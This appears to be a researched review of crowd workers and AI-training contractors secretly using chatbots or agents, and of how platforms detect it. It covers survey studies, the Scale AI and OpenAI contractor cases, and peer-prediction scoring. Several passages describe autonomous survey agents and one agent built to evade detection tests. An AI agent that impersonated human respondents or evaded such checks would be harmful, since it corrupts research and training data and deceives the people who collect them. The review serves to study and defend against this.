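Researchers approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7 percent of unassisted ones. The approval rate for assisted free-text answers was about the same as for assisted ratings and choices. In 61 cases, the chat contained an instruction forbidding AI, and a manual check confirmed the classifier's label. Sixty of these submissions reached a payment decision, and all were paid. A sample of 60 can't rule out a rejection rate of about 5 percent, but the risk of rejection for workers is evidently small.

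This is compatible with the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues if researchers usually fail to notice AI use. Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had noticed it, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, but only five used an automated detector. Another 56 had never observed AI use.

Payment also protects a worker's approval rating. Researchers often admit only people with high ratings. Xu and Malkin, for example, required more than 98 percent. At the rate above, a worker with 217 assisted submissions would have about one rejected, so an approval filter would let nearly all heavy users through. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs about each worker across many studies. If a platform could identify the heaviest 5 percent in advance, removing them would eliminate most of the assisted submissions.

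### How 1 percent and a third can both be right

The estimate of a third came from one laborious writing task, while the estimate of 1 percent covers everything the workers did, so both can be right. Suppose, for example, that one submission in 50 is a task like the summaries, with AI use at 33 percent, and that the other 49 have a rate of about a third of 1 percent. The average is then about 1 percent, and the summary-like tasks account for about two-thirds of all AI use. Sehgal and colleagues also regard the two results as compatible.

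Studies also define AI use differently. A classifier applied to the finished summary may flag a worker's own text after a chatbot has polished it, whereas Sehgal and colleagues excluded such help. Other studies on Prolific have used even broader signs of AI use. Rilla and colleagues, in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), found that 45 percent of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Someone might copy a question to translate it or look up a word, so this figure is closer to an upper limit on AI use than an estimate of it.

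*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a keystroke study by Asher and colleagues, found that about 9 percent of participants gave answers that suggested outside help. These participants did better than the others, by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, but their questionnaire answers were less consistent, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. Shared locations could mean that one person was using several accounts or that somebody else was answering, so the 9 percent may include people who got help from a human.

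For human feedback data, the matched histories are most relevant to a mixed set of short rating tasks, while the one-third estimate remains the better guide to example answers. Lin (2026) rates text-rich tasks as the most exposed and supervised or identity-checked settings as less exposed in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. Both ratings apply to contractors who write long answers for a company that has verified their identity.

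### Agents that answer with no person involved

A person still takes part in all these cases. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood reported building an AI agent that could complete surveys alone. It passed 99.8 percent of attention checks, the simple questions researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents.

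Westwood showed that an agent could answer a survey well, and the dispute since then has mostly been about whether agents are actually doing so on commercial platforms. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have confused three situations: a person asks a chatbot for help, a person gives an agent a link and lets it complete the survey, or an agent holds a platform account and takes part in study after study without human involvement. The third is much harder to achieve, because the account needs a credible identity and history, and the platform can compare its behaviour across studies. Rothschild and colleagues say that Westwood demonstrated the second situation but never tested the third.

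Leib Litman, a cofounder of the platform CloudResearch, made a similar point in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science. He compared Westwood's test to emptying a piggy bank instead of a bank vault. Westwood replied that if a government professor can build such an agent, groups that want to profit from surveys can too. But he agreed that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the money. The two therefore disagree less about what is happening now than the title of Westwood's paper suggests.

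Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3 percent of the questionnaire responses they collected on Mechanical Turk came from humans. Litman's team later showed pictures of objects whose names differ between American and Indian English to workers with a record of poor data, and 96 percent of them gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The team also interviewed problematic respondents by video and found that they were people trying to earn money, many of them with poor English.

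Evidence from response times has been no more conclusive. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that unusual patterns in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. Chetverikov (2026) objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues replied in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, accepting that the signs they found could not establish that bots were present, but maintaining that such studies remain vulnerable.

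A letter by Westwood and Frederick (2026) presented what its title called "empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial". They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. These signs can't distinguish an AI agent from a person who pastes a chatbot's answer, so even an accurate count of AI use would not show how many respondents were agents. Rothschild and colleagues add that the letter does not provide the survey, the sampling method or the analysis, and that the rate of AI use it reports is probably higher than a researcher would find after normal quality controls.

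Rothschild and colleagues have a commercial connection to the question. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026. None of this shows that their objections are wrong, and readers can check them against the papers.

### Two attempts to count agents

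Gordon also led the largest count so far, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms and looked mainly for technical signs that software was operating the browser. Detection rates were 11 to 16 percent on Mechanical Turk and at or below 1 percent on every other platform. Retraction Watch described the same pattern in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, reporting under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve providers and about 16 percent of 400 from a thirteenth, Mechanical Turk.

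The responses that the check caught on Mechanical Turk were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, as responses from simple scripted bots have for decades. When the researchers ran chatbots through the survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The Mechanical Turk rate therefore probably doesn't measure AI agents.

Prolific paid for this study and built the detection tool. Two of its authors are employees and a third is a former adviser. The others told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Prolific sells access to participants and has advertised the findings. In the open letter *The AI agent debate in online research*, the company's chief executive, Bradley (2026), cites them as evidence that the threat is still largely hypothetical, and says that directly managed panels such as Prolific's cost far less per good respondent than marketplaces do.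 The company also promises customers double their money back for any response in which an agent is found. However, the earlier Prolific summary study also had authors from the company, and it reported one of the highest rates of AI use.

In testing, the tool caught all 125 runs by five AI agents and flagged none of 124 humans. A high false-positive rate is unlikely, because the tool flagged so few of the real respondents. Missed agents are the greater concern, since the test covered only five agents, one of which Prolific had built. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not released the tool. Rothschild and colleagues make the same complaint about Westwood, who withheld his agent's code. Outside researchers can't check either claim, though Prolific and Westwood may both have good reasons for secrecy, since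 fraudsters could use a published agent or learn from a published detector what to avoid.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), none of them from Prolific, provide a check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They began with 12 tests for AI agents and had 211 people take the survey in person to be sure that each respondent was human. Humans often failed several of the tests, so the researchers kept five that caught commercial agents but rarely caught people, and flagged anyone who failed at least one. This flagged 2.4 percent of the people tested in person and every commercial agent working from simple instructions. The table gives the results for seven platforms, both raw and adjusted for false positives with the Rogan–Gladen formula, assuming that the tests catch every agent.

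| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Prolific's failure rate is not significantly different from that of people tested in person. Elsewhere the rates are well above Gordon and colleagues' 1 percent, probably because the two teams counted different things. People who paste text or look up answers can also fail the tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used, while Gordon and colleagues mainly checked for software controlling the browser. The adjusted figures are therefore better read as the share of suspicious responses than of agents.

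Both counts could have missed agents good enough to pass as people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked outside experts to design agents that would evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. One agent, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on them, evaded them every time. But it took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so anyone using it to earn money would have made a loss.

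That adequately explains why something possible in a demonstration could still be rare on survey platforms. The economics are less reassuring for human feedback data, because someone running an agent at $6 per session could make a profit if a company pays several dollars for each carefully considered preference label. Running costs may also fall. However, data companies can check identities more thoroughly than an open marketplace can, and their contractors often work for them over long periods. Xu and Malkin saw no agents among their participants in the summer of 2025, but such tools were not yet widely available, so their result is already out of date as a measure of the risk.

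### How far a small share can move a result

The effect of AI answers on an average depends on how many there are and how much they differ from human ones:

shift = share of AI answers × (average AI answer − average human answer)

According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that AI assistance in 4.4 percent of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Under the formula, AI and human answers would have to differ by about 52 points, for instance if 92 percent of AI answers and 40 percent of human answers were "yes". With the same difference but an AI share of 1 percent, the result would move by about half a point.

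AI answers can make a real effect harder to detect in an experiment. Simulations by Asher and colleagues estimated that AI assistance in 10 percent of responses would reduce a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. That matches what you'd expect if the treatment had no effect on AI-assisted answers, since 90 percent of 0.40 is 0.36. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a 10 percent smaller effect requires about 23 percent more participants. Asher and colleagues put the increase at up to 30 percent. With 1 percent assistance, the effect would fall only to about 0.396.

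Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found a shift in actual responses. They asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person, but the two groups no longer differed significantly after the researchers removed everyone who failed a test. However, people who use AI on surveys may be more likely to approve of it, so the ratings don't show that AI changed anyone's answer.

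The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. In the earlier hypothetical example, if annotators copied 1 percent of their labels from the chatbot, answer A's share would rise only from 40 to 40.6 percent, too little to affect the reward model much. If they copied 40 percent, A would win with 62 percent.

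## Contractors who used AI while training commercial chatbots

The measurements so far come from open platforms, where researchers can recruit and test workers. Contractors for data companies work on confidential projects, so outsiders know about their AI use mainly from leaked documents and anonymous interviews. Journalists have described two cases in some detail: Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024, and several OpenAI projects in 2026.

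### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI recruits contractors through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier, and sells their work to AI developers. In June 2025, Sam Blum reported in *Inc.* on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to use specialists to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with spam, which the documents described as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Landymore describes the findings in detail in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

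The last item probably refers to written explanations of how a contractor reached an answer. If so, it was the most damaging of the three, because Google was presumably paying for an expert's reasoning. A chatbot's explanation is also harder to spot than gibberish, because it is fluent and a reviewer who doesn't know the subject may find nothing wrong with it.

Contractors submitted enough AI-written material that internal guidance advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a free tool for detecting it. The published findings don't separate AI text from other spam, so its share can't be worked out from them. A former queue manager, who reviewed contractors' work, recalled that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the project, but some of them may have typed nonsense without using a chatbot.

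According to the same manager, Scale did no background checks and did not verify the degrees that clients required. Former contractors said that Scale paid many spammers anyway, and that some of those it removed came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Some memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans exclude honest workers, and spammers can get around them with a VPN.

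A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". A company trying to remove spam would be expected to have documents about it. But the former queue manager said there were too few people to track the spammers down, and the reporting includes no check of what Google received. Landymore wonders how much of the material ended up in Google's models but offers no evidence that any did.

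*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) recounts that Business Insider found 85 more Scale documents the same month, open to anyone who had the link. They included at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects, which described weaknesses of Google's chatbot Bard, and spreadsheets that labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other files named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Since cheating could mean many things, the lists add little to the evidence on AI use. They are better evidence that Scale sometimes removed the wrong people.

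### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

The second case came out in September 2026 in two articles on the technology news site 404 Media. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and assess the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates them from 1 to 7.

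Under the instructions, contractors mark replies down for sycophancy (flattery or too-ready agreement), emojis, a patronising tone and "AI-speak". ChatGPT also shouldn't pretend to be human. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, it may say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to". Contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but otherwise don't check accuracy.

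A chatbot could write the summary and the critique, or supply only the rating. Either would be a particular problem on a project like this, because OpenAI is paying people to notice chatbots' faults. A chatbot that tends to flatter users, for example, might not mark down a flattering reply.

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI. Cox had obtained more internal documents and interviewed three contractors from various OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than 10,000 people. The article doesn't link the dismissals to Project Lily specifically.

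Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said colleagues used it "all the time" and that it was the surest way to be removed quickly: "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

One document sets rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work and look for AI use. Reviewers may not use AI to review or to write comments, and the ban includes AI translation and Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. They also may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and they must not tell the contractors they are checking why they suspect AI.

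Two of the people Cox interviewed had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI. A Mercor spokesperson said that the company's contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the article.

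The reporting therefore establishes that contractors on OpenAI projects used AI and that companies dismissed people for it. The contractors, the documents and Mercor's statement agree on this, but none of them gives a rate. "Tons" out of thousands could mean 50 people or 500. Even an exact count of dismissals wouldn't be enough to calculate the rate without knowing what share of AI users the reviewers catch. If a project with 10,000 contractors removes 100 for using AI, and reviewers catch half of those who do, then 2 percent use it. If reviewers catch one in 20, the share is 20 percent.

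The reporting also doesn't show harm to a released model. The Russian news site The Insider notes that the Project Lily materials don't identify the model OpenAI is training with the work. Even if they did, tracing an effect would require knowing which labels involved AI, how they differed from what the contractors would have chosen, and how many of them OpenAI used. According to HuffPost Greece, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham considers model collapse a worst case that probably isn't happening in practice, since even 10 percent human data would prevent it. His view offers some reassurance about a general decline in quality, but copied labels could still cause a smaller shift towards a chatbot's preferences long before a model collapsed.

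### A contractor who picked bad answers on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This sabotage affects the data differently from AI use. If 80 percent of careful annotators would prefer answer A, and one annotator in ten chooses at random, A's share drops to 77 percent. If that annotator always picks the answer they think is worse, it drops to 74 percent. Annotators who do this can reverse the majority only if they make up more than half of the total, whereas in the earlier hypothetical, labels copied from a chatbot reversed it at about 18 percent. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference among hundreds of other raters, which is probably right for one person acting alone.

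### Why a company would forbid detectors

Supervisors on the Google programme were advised to use an AI detector, while reviewers on the OpenAI project were forbidden to because, according to the document Cox quotes, detectors "are not reliable." GPTZero, the detector the document names, missed four of ten ChatGPT summaries in the first Mechanical Turk study. Many critiques and comments are shorter than those summaries, which makes them even harder to judge.

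There are other good reasons for the rule that the quoted passage doesn't mention. Anyone can use a public detector, so a contractor who knows that reviewers rely on one can keep rewording a chatbot's answer until it passes. Reviewers would also have to paste material into another company's website, and contractors' critiques may quote private conversations. And because a score such as "92 percent AI" looks like a measurement, a reviewer who had doubts might defer to it, just as annotators can defer to a model's suggested label.

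Without detectors, reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as frequent em dashes, and very fast work. Each is weak evidence. Many people use em dashes, and of the two crowd-work studies that measured speed, one linked AI use to faster work and the other to slower work. Reviewers are therefore told to judge the overall pattern.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what this instruction can achieve. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 pieces of work by each of three contractors. The first is honest, and their work looks suspicious 5 percent of the time by chance. The second uses AI, and their work looks suspicious 50 percent of the time. The third is honest but writes in a formal, tidy style that looks suspicious 30 percent of the time. The table gives each contractor's chance of removal under a strict rule and a more lenient rule.

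| Contractor | Removed after 1 suspicious piece | Removed after 4 suspicious pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary style | 64% | 1.6% |
| Honest, formal style | 99.9% | 89% |
| Uses AI | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

Waiting for a pattern protects the first contractor very well and lets very few additional AI users go undetected. Even so, it would wrongly flag 1.6 percent of honest contractors, or 160 out of 10,000. It hardly protects the formal writer, because the errors are not independent. The same habit triggers suspicion every time. A reviewer who sees it in piece after piece will grow more confident, although the later pieces add no new evidence. People who learned English from textbooks or who write reports for a living might well fall into this group, and companies recruit specialists for their professional backgrounds.

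Reviewers may also never find out when they are wrong. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But the other contractors who answer can only guess. If several of them have learned to distrust em dashes, they can agree with each other even if that rule doesn't work.

Keeping the grounds for suspicion secret makes this worse. The document explains that people can hide AI use more easily if they know what reviewers look for, which is surely true. But a contractor told only that the work lacks "authenticity" can't explain that the em dashes are an old habit, or produce an earlier draft. A company could reduce the risk without revealing its methods, for example by having a second reviewer judge the work without knowing the first one's opinion, or by asking the contractor how they reached a particular answer.

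The ban on Grammarly and translation tools also applies to reviewers who form their own judgements. If a reviewer writes a comment in Spanish and translates it with software, the opinion is the reviewer's but the wording comes from a model, which matters if developers train on the comment. A blanket ban is simpler to enforce than a rule that separates help with wording from help with judgement, but it treats reviewers who only corrected their grammar the same as those who never read the conversation.

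### Why contractors turn to AI

In June 2026, *New Scientist* published interviews with AI trainers who had used chatbots to do their work. HuffPost Greece gives a full account of what three of them said under the names Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice called the practice widespread. She said every company she had worked for had clear rules against it and was visibly trying to catch people, but she didn't think they could stop it. She felt no guilt, and blamed employers who pay struggling people very little, hire them for the shortest time possible and end projects without warning. Planet Earth & Beyond's *"AI Inbreeding" Is Making An Already Bad Problem Even Worse* quotes her as saying that companies wanting quality data "should offer quality contracts".

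Carol began using AI to check her work for breaches of the project's guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through a chatbot. Her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help with the scenario and another to help create the files that go with it. She feels somewhat guilty, and stresses that at first she mainly wanted to avoid mistakes.

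Her account suggests that strict quality control can encourage AI use. A contractor who may lose the job over one badly rated task has reason to want a second opinion, and a chatbot is always available. A chatbot becomes more useful the more often the guidelines change. Tom's Hardware reports that a Project Lily reviewer told 404 Media the project's guidelines kept changing and often contradicted one another.

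Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes similar pressure elsewhere. Victoria (a pseudonym), a communications specialist, worked on a project for a leading AI developer. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce also tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. On Slack, colleagues worried that a single poor rating or missed update could end their contracts. The article doesn't report that any of them used AI, so it is evidence of the conditions Alice and Carol complained about, but not of how workers responded.

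Boredom is another reason contractors use AI. The contractor who showed Cox the termination letter had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that many annotators belong to private WhatsApp groups, where they learn tricks from one another, such as having AI models do the work, hiding their location and keeping several accounts in case they lose one.

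These accounts come from a handful of people, nearly all of them anonymous, and someone caught breaking a rule may prefer an explanation that blames the employer. Still, the accounts describe quite different kinds of use. Alice had a model do her tasks, while Carol at first did the work herself and used a model to check it. Carol's early labels might have been nearly the same without AI, except where the model's output led her to abandon a sound judgement.

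### Better contracts or stricter enforcement

One view is that companies cause the problem themselves through how they hire and pay. The sociologist Antonio Casilli takes this view of Scale AI in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, where he argues that the company's "expert" programmes relied on mass hiring without proper vetting, and that it deliberately mismatched workers and tasks to justify low pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that Outlier paid below the legal minimum wage in several countries, including $7 to a worker in Germany, and that time spent joining a project could go unpaid. A study by American labour groups, which White excerpts, links workers' lack of control over their work to lower output and "higher-risk AI systems". The unions behind the study have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits what workers in other reports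 describe.

But low pay can't be the whole explanation. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, and among the Prolific workers who shared their ChatGPT histories, using it for help was more common on better-paid studies. The method of payment may matter more than the amount. Someone paid by the hour gains little by finishing early, but if the company won't pay for time beyond a fixed limit, as Victoria's wouldn't, the hourly wage works like a fee per task and workers benefit from taking shortcuts.

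The other view, which Mercor expressed in its statement and Scale in its reply to *Inc.*, is that rules, monitoring and dismissals can contain the problem. Mercor also screens applicants through a video interview with an AI and claims to accept only 1 or 2 percent of them, according to Bianet. But passing a selection test doesn't show that people will keep doing the work themselves once hired. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Today an applicant might pass that kind of test with a chatbot's help, and a good chatbot might pass it alone.

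According to English excerpts from the *New Scientist* article, posted by a forum user called Infrapink, Bob used AI against the rules while working for Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. Outlier tracked workers with Hubstaff, a program that takes screenshots at random moments, and Bob looked through the screenshots for signs of AI use. HuffPost Greece adds that he found ChatGPT open in tabs, some of them minimised, and desktop folders whose names suggested AI use. At least one Mercor contractor also had to install monitoring software, according to Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*.

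Unlike judging style, screenshots can expose copied ratings as well as copied text. If ChatGPT is visible on a contractor's screen for a tenth of the working time and the program takes six screenshots an hour, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one screenshot will show it within four hours. But screenshots won't catch a contractor who uses ChatGPT on a phone, and they only help if somebody checks them and cares about what they show. Bob said that management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning".

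Monitoring has also led to legal claims. Bianet reports that contractors brought several class-action lawsuits against Mercor in April 2026, after a security breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. The same month, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring and unpaid waiting time.

The threat of dismissal deters contractors only if they have something to lose. For a contractor thinking purely about money, the expected cost of cheating is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the project would still have paid. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent and the pay is $50 an hour, a contractor with three more months of work at 20 hours a week stands to lose about $13,000, so the expected cost is about $1,300. With three hours of work left, it is $15. Short, unpredictable projects therefore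 weaken the threat of dismissal, and a company that offered steadier work would probably deter more cheating with the same monitoring.

Contractors who have been removed can also return by buying another account, with a clean record and a different name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* uncovered a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies, driven partly by the higher wages that accounts in Western countries earn. When someone uses a bought account, the company doesn't know who is doing the work or how they are doing it.

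Alice believes that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught, since anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid its usual mannerisms. If she is right, dismissals remove the careless users first, and the AI text that remains will be harder to recognise. That is a reason to be cautious about any company's confidence in its own enforcement, because a project full of well-disguised AI work would produce as few dismissals as a project with none. Ratings are even harder to police. When a contractor reads a chatbot's rating on a phone and clicks the same number, there is no AI text for reviewers to recognise and screenshots don't show the chatbot, so the company can examine only the labels.

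## Finding copied labels when no correct answer is known

A single copied label looks like an honest one, so evidence of copying has to come from patterns across many labels. Developers usually have no correct answers to check the labels against, because they collected the labels to find out what people prefer.

### Detectors need text

Text detectors can't be used on preference labels, because a label contains no words written by the annotator. Pangram (2025), a company that sells a text detector, requires at least 50 words before it gives a verdict, because a single word is weak evidence. Its example is "delve", which appears nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing in its data, but which anyone might use once.

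Wang and colleagues partly got around the problem of short answers by examining each respondent's whole survey. They compare each respondent with a few people known to be human on four measures, including how much answer length varies and how many questions the person answers. AI agents tended to fill in more of the optional questions and to write answers of similar length, though preference labels have no answer lengths to compare. The researchers judged detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen AI submission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their method averaged 0.75 on AI agents, compared with 0.61 for the best text detectors, but fell to 0.66 when they removed half of the open-ended questions.

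Some tools instead track what a worker does on the page. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* lists copying, pasting and switching tabs among the signs of chatbot use. But extending the company's check from free text to ratings would help only a little. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, many suspected AI users did not switch tabs often, and many other people did.

On six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions, the people whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI answered differently from everyone else. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. The researchers could not tell whether a chatbot had picked those options or the respondents had clicked carelessly. This matters in practice because about half of the AI-assisted submissions in the matched chat histories involved bounded responses.

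### Why agreement is misleading

A common way to check labels is to give the same item to several people and distrust anyone who often disagrees with the rest. This catches people who click at random, but it can miss people who copy a chatbot's choices, because those choices often resemble the ones people make themselves.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model blends in with human raters. The researchers took film ratings from a group of 19 people, replaced one person at a time with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.199 both before and after the replacement, but fell to 0.164 when they substituted random ratings. On a second task, judging whether political statements were true, alpha was 0.098 for humans alone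 and 0.100 with the model. The results on that task varied too much for the researchers to conclude that the model was equivalent to a person, but monitoring alpha would not have revealed the substitution.

When several annotators copy from the same chatbot, they raise the average agreement between annotators because their labels match each other. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other 73 percent of the time, as the InstructGPT contractors did, and the chatbot agrees with them equally often. If three annotators in ten copy its answers, an honest annotator still agrees with others 73 percent of the time on average, while a copier averages 81 percent. A company that removed the annotators with the lowest agreement would mostly remove honest ones.

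### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

Economists and computer scientists have worked since 2005 on the related problem of how to reward honest effort when nobody can check whether answers are correct. That year, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which rewards people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. As *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) recounts, the original scheme required whoever collected the answers to know in advance how different people's judgements are related. Later versions avoid this by having each person answer many questions.

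The correlated agreement mechanism, described in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016), gives a worker credit for agreeing with a peer on the same question and deducts credit when the worker's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. Because the second kind of match is between answers to different questions, it shows how much agreement arises simply because some answers are common.

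Suppose that 5 percent of a set of messages are toxic, and that two honest workers each mark 5 percent as toxic and agree on 94 percent of messages. A lazy worker who always answers "not toxic" agrees with either of them on 95 percent of messages, slightly more than they agree with each other. But the lazy worker's labels also match theirs 95 percent of the time when the labels are for different messages. The score subtracts this second rate from the first, so the lazy worker scores zero. The two honest workers' labels match only 90.5 percent of the time across different messages, so they score 0.035.

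Shnayder and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no strategy pays workers more in equilibrium than honest reporting, and that strategies that avoid the effort of forming a judgement pay strictly less. The proof depends on workers having no easy, shared source of answers. A chatbot is such a source, because workers who copy from it agree on the same question far more than across different questions.

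### Scoring what the model cannot explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapted the mechanism to this problem. The final version of their paper, *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They compare workers only within groups of questions to which a model gave the same answer. The steps are:

1. The requester has a model answer the questions, or a sample of them.
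2. The requester sorts the questions into groups by the model's answer, for instance all those where it chose A.
3. For each question a worker answered, the requester picks a random peer who answered it too, and adds a point if the two agree.
4. The requester then picks another question from the same group that the peer answered, and subtracts a point if the peer's answer there matches the worker's answer to the first question.
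5. The requester averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

In symbols, where k runs over the model's possible answers:

score = Σₖ P(model answers k) × [P(agree on the same question | k) − P(agree on different questions | k)]

With two options, agreeing means giving the same answer, but with more options the method uses the data to determine which pairs of answers count as agreement. A pair counts if it appears on the same question more often than expected by chance, given the model's answer. "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" could therefore count as agreeing.

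In a simple example of the grouping, workers choose between A and B, and a model picks each half the time. Each honest worker matches the model on 70 percent of questions, and any two honest workers match each other on 76 percent. Copiers always give the model's answer.

Without the grouping, any two workers' answers to different questions match half the time, because everyone picks A half the time. A pair's score is how often they agree on the same question minus this 0.50. Two honest workers score 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26, and two copiers score higher, at 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50.

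On questions where the model chose A, honest workers choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Two honest workers therefore agree across different questions 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. They agree on the same question 76 percent of the time, so their score is 0.76 − 0.58 = 0.18. Two copiers answer A to every question in this group, so they always agree, whether on the same question or different ones, and their score is zero. The results are the same for questions where the model chose B.

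| Pair of workers | Agree on same question | Score without grouping | Agree on different questions in a group | Score with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 76% | 0.26 | 58% | 0.18 |
| One honest worker and one copier | 70% | 0.20 | 70% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |

The honest workers' 0.18 comes from the questions on which they both contradict the model. Where the model chose A, both workers choose B on 18 percent of questions. Chance would produce only 9 percent, so something about those questions led both workers to the same answer independently of the model.

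The table also shows that the older mechanism, which doesn't use grouping, can be good enough when few workers copy. Without grouping, a lone copier among honest peers scores 0.20, compared with 0.26 for honest workers, and would stand out if there were enough labels. As more people copy, copiers are paired with each other more often and their average score rises, matching the honest average once one worker in six copies. With grouping, copiers score zero however many there are, but honest workers' scores also fall because they are paired with fewer honest peers.

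### What has to be true

The method works only if the requester's model resembles the one the workers copied. Suppose the copiers in the example all use another chatbot, whose answers match the requester's model on 80 percent of questions. Within a group, two copiers still give the same answer to every question, but their answers to different questions match only 68 percent of the time. They score 0.32, while honest workers score 0.18. With these numbers, the two chatbots would have to match on more than 90 percent of questions for an honest pair to score higher than a pair of copiers.

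The method also works only if people share information that the model lacks, so that they tend to disagree with it on the same questions. If honest workers disagreed with the model only because of unrelated mistakes and quirks, they would agree with each other 58 percent of the time on the same question too, and would score zero like the copiers.

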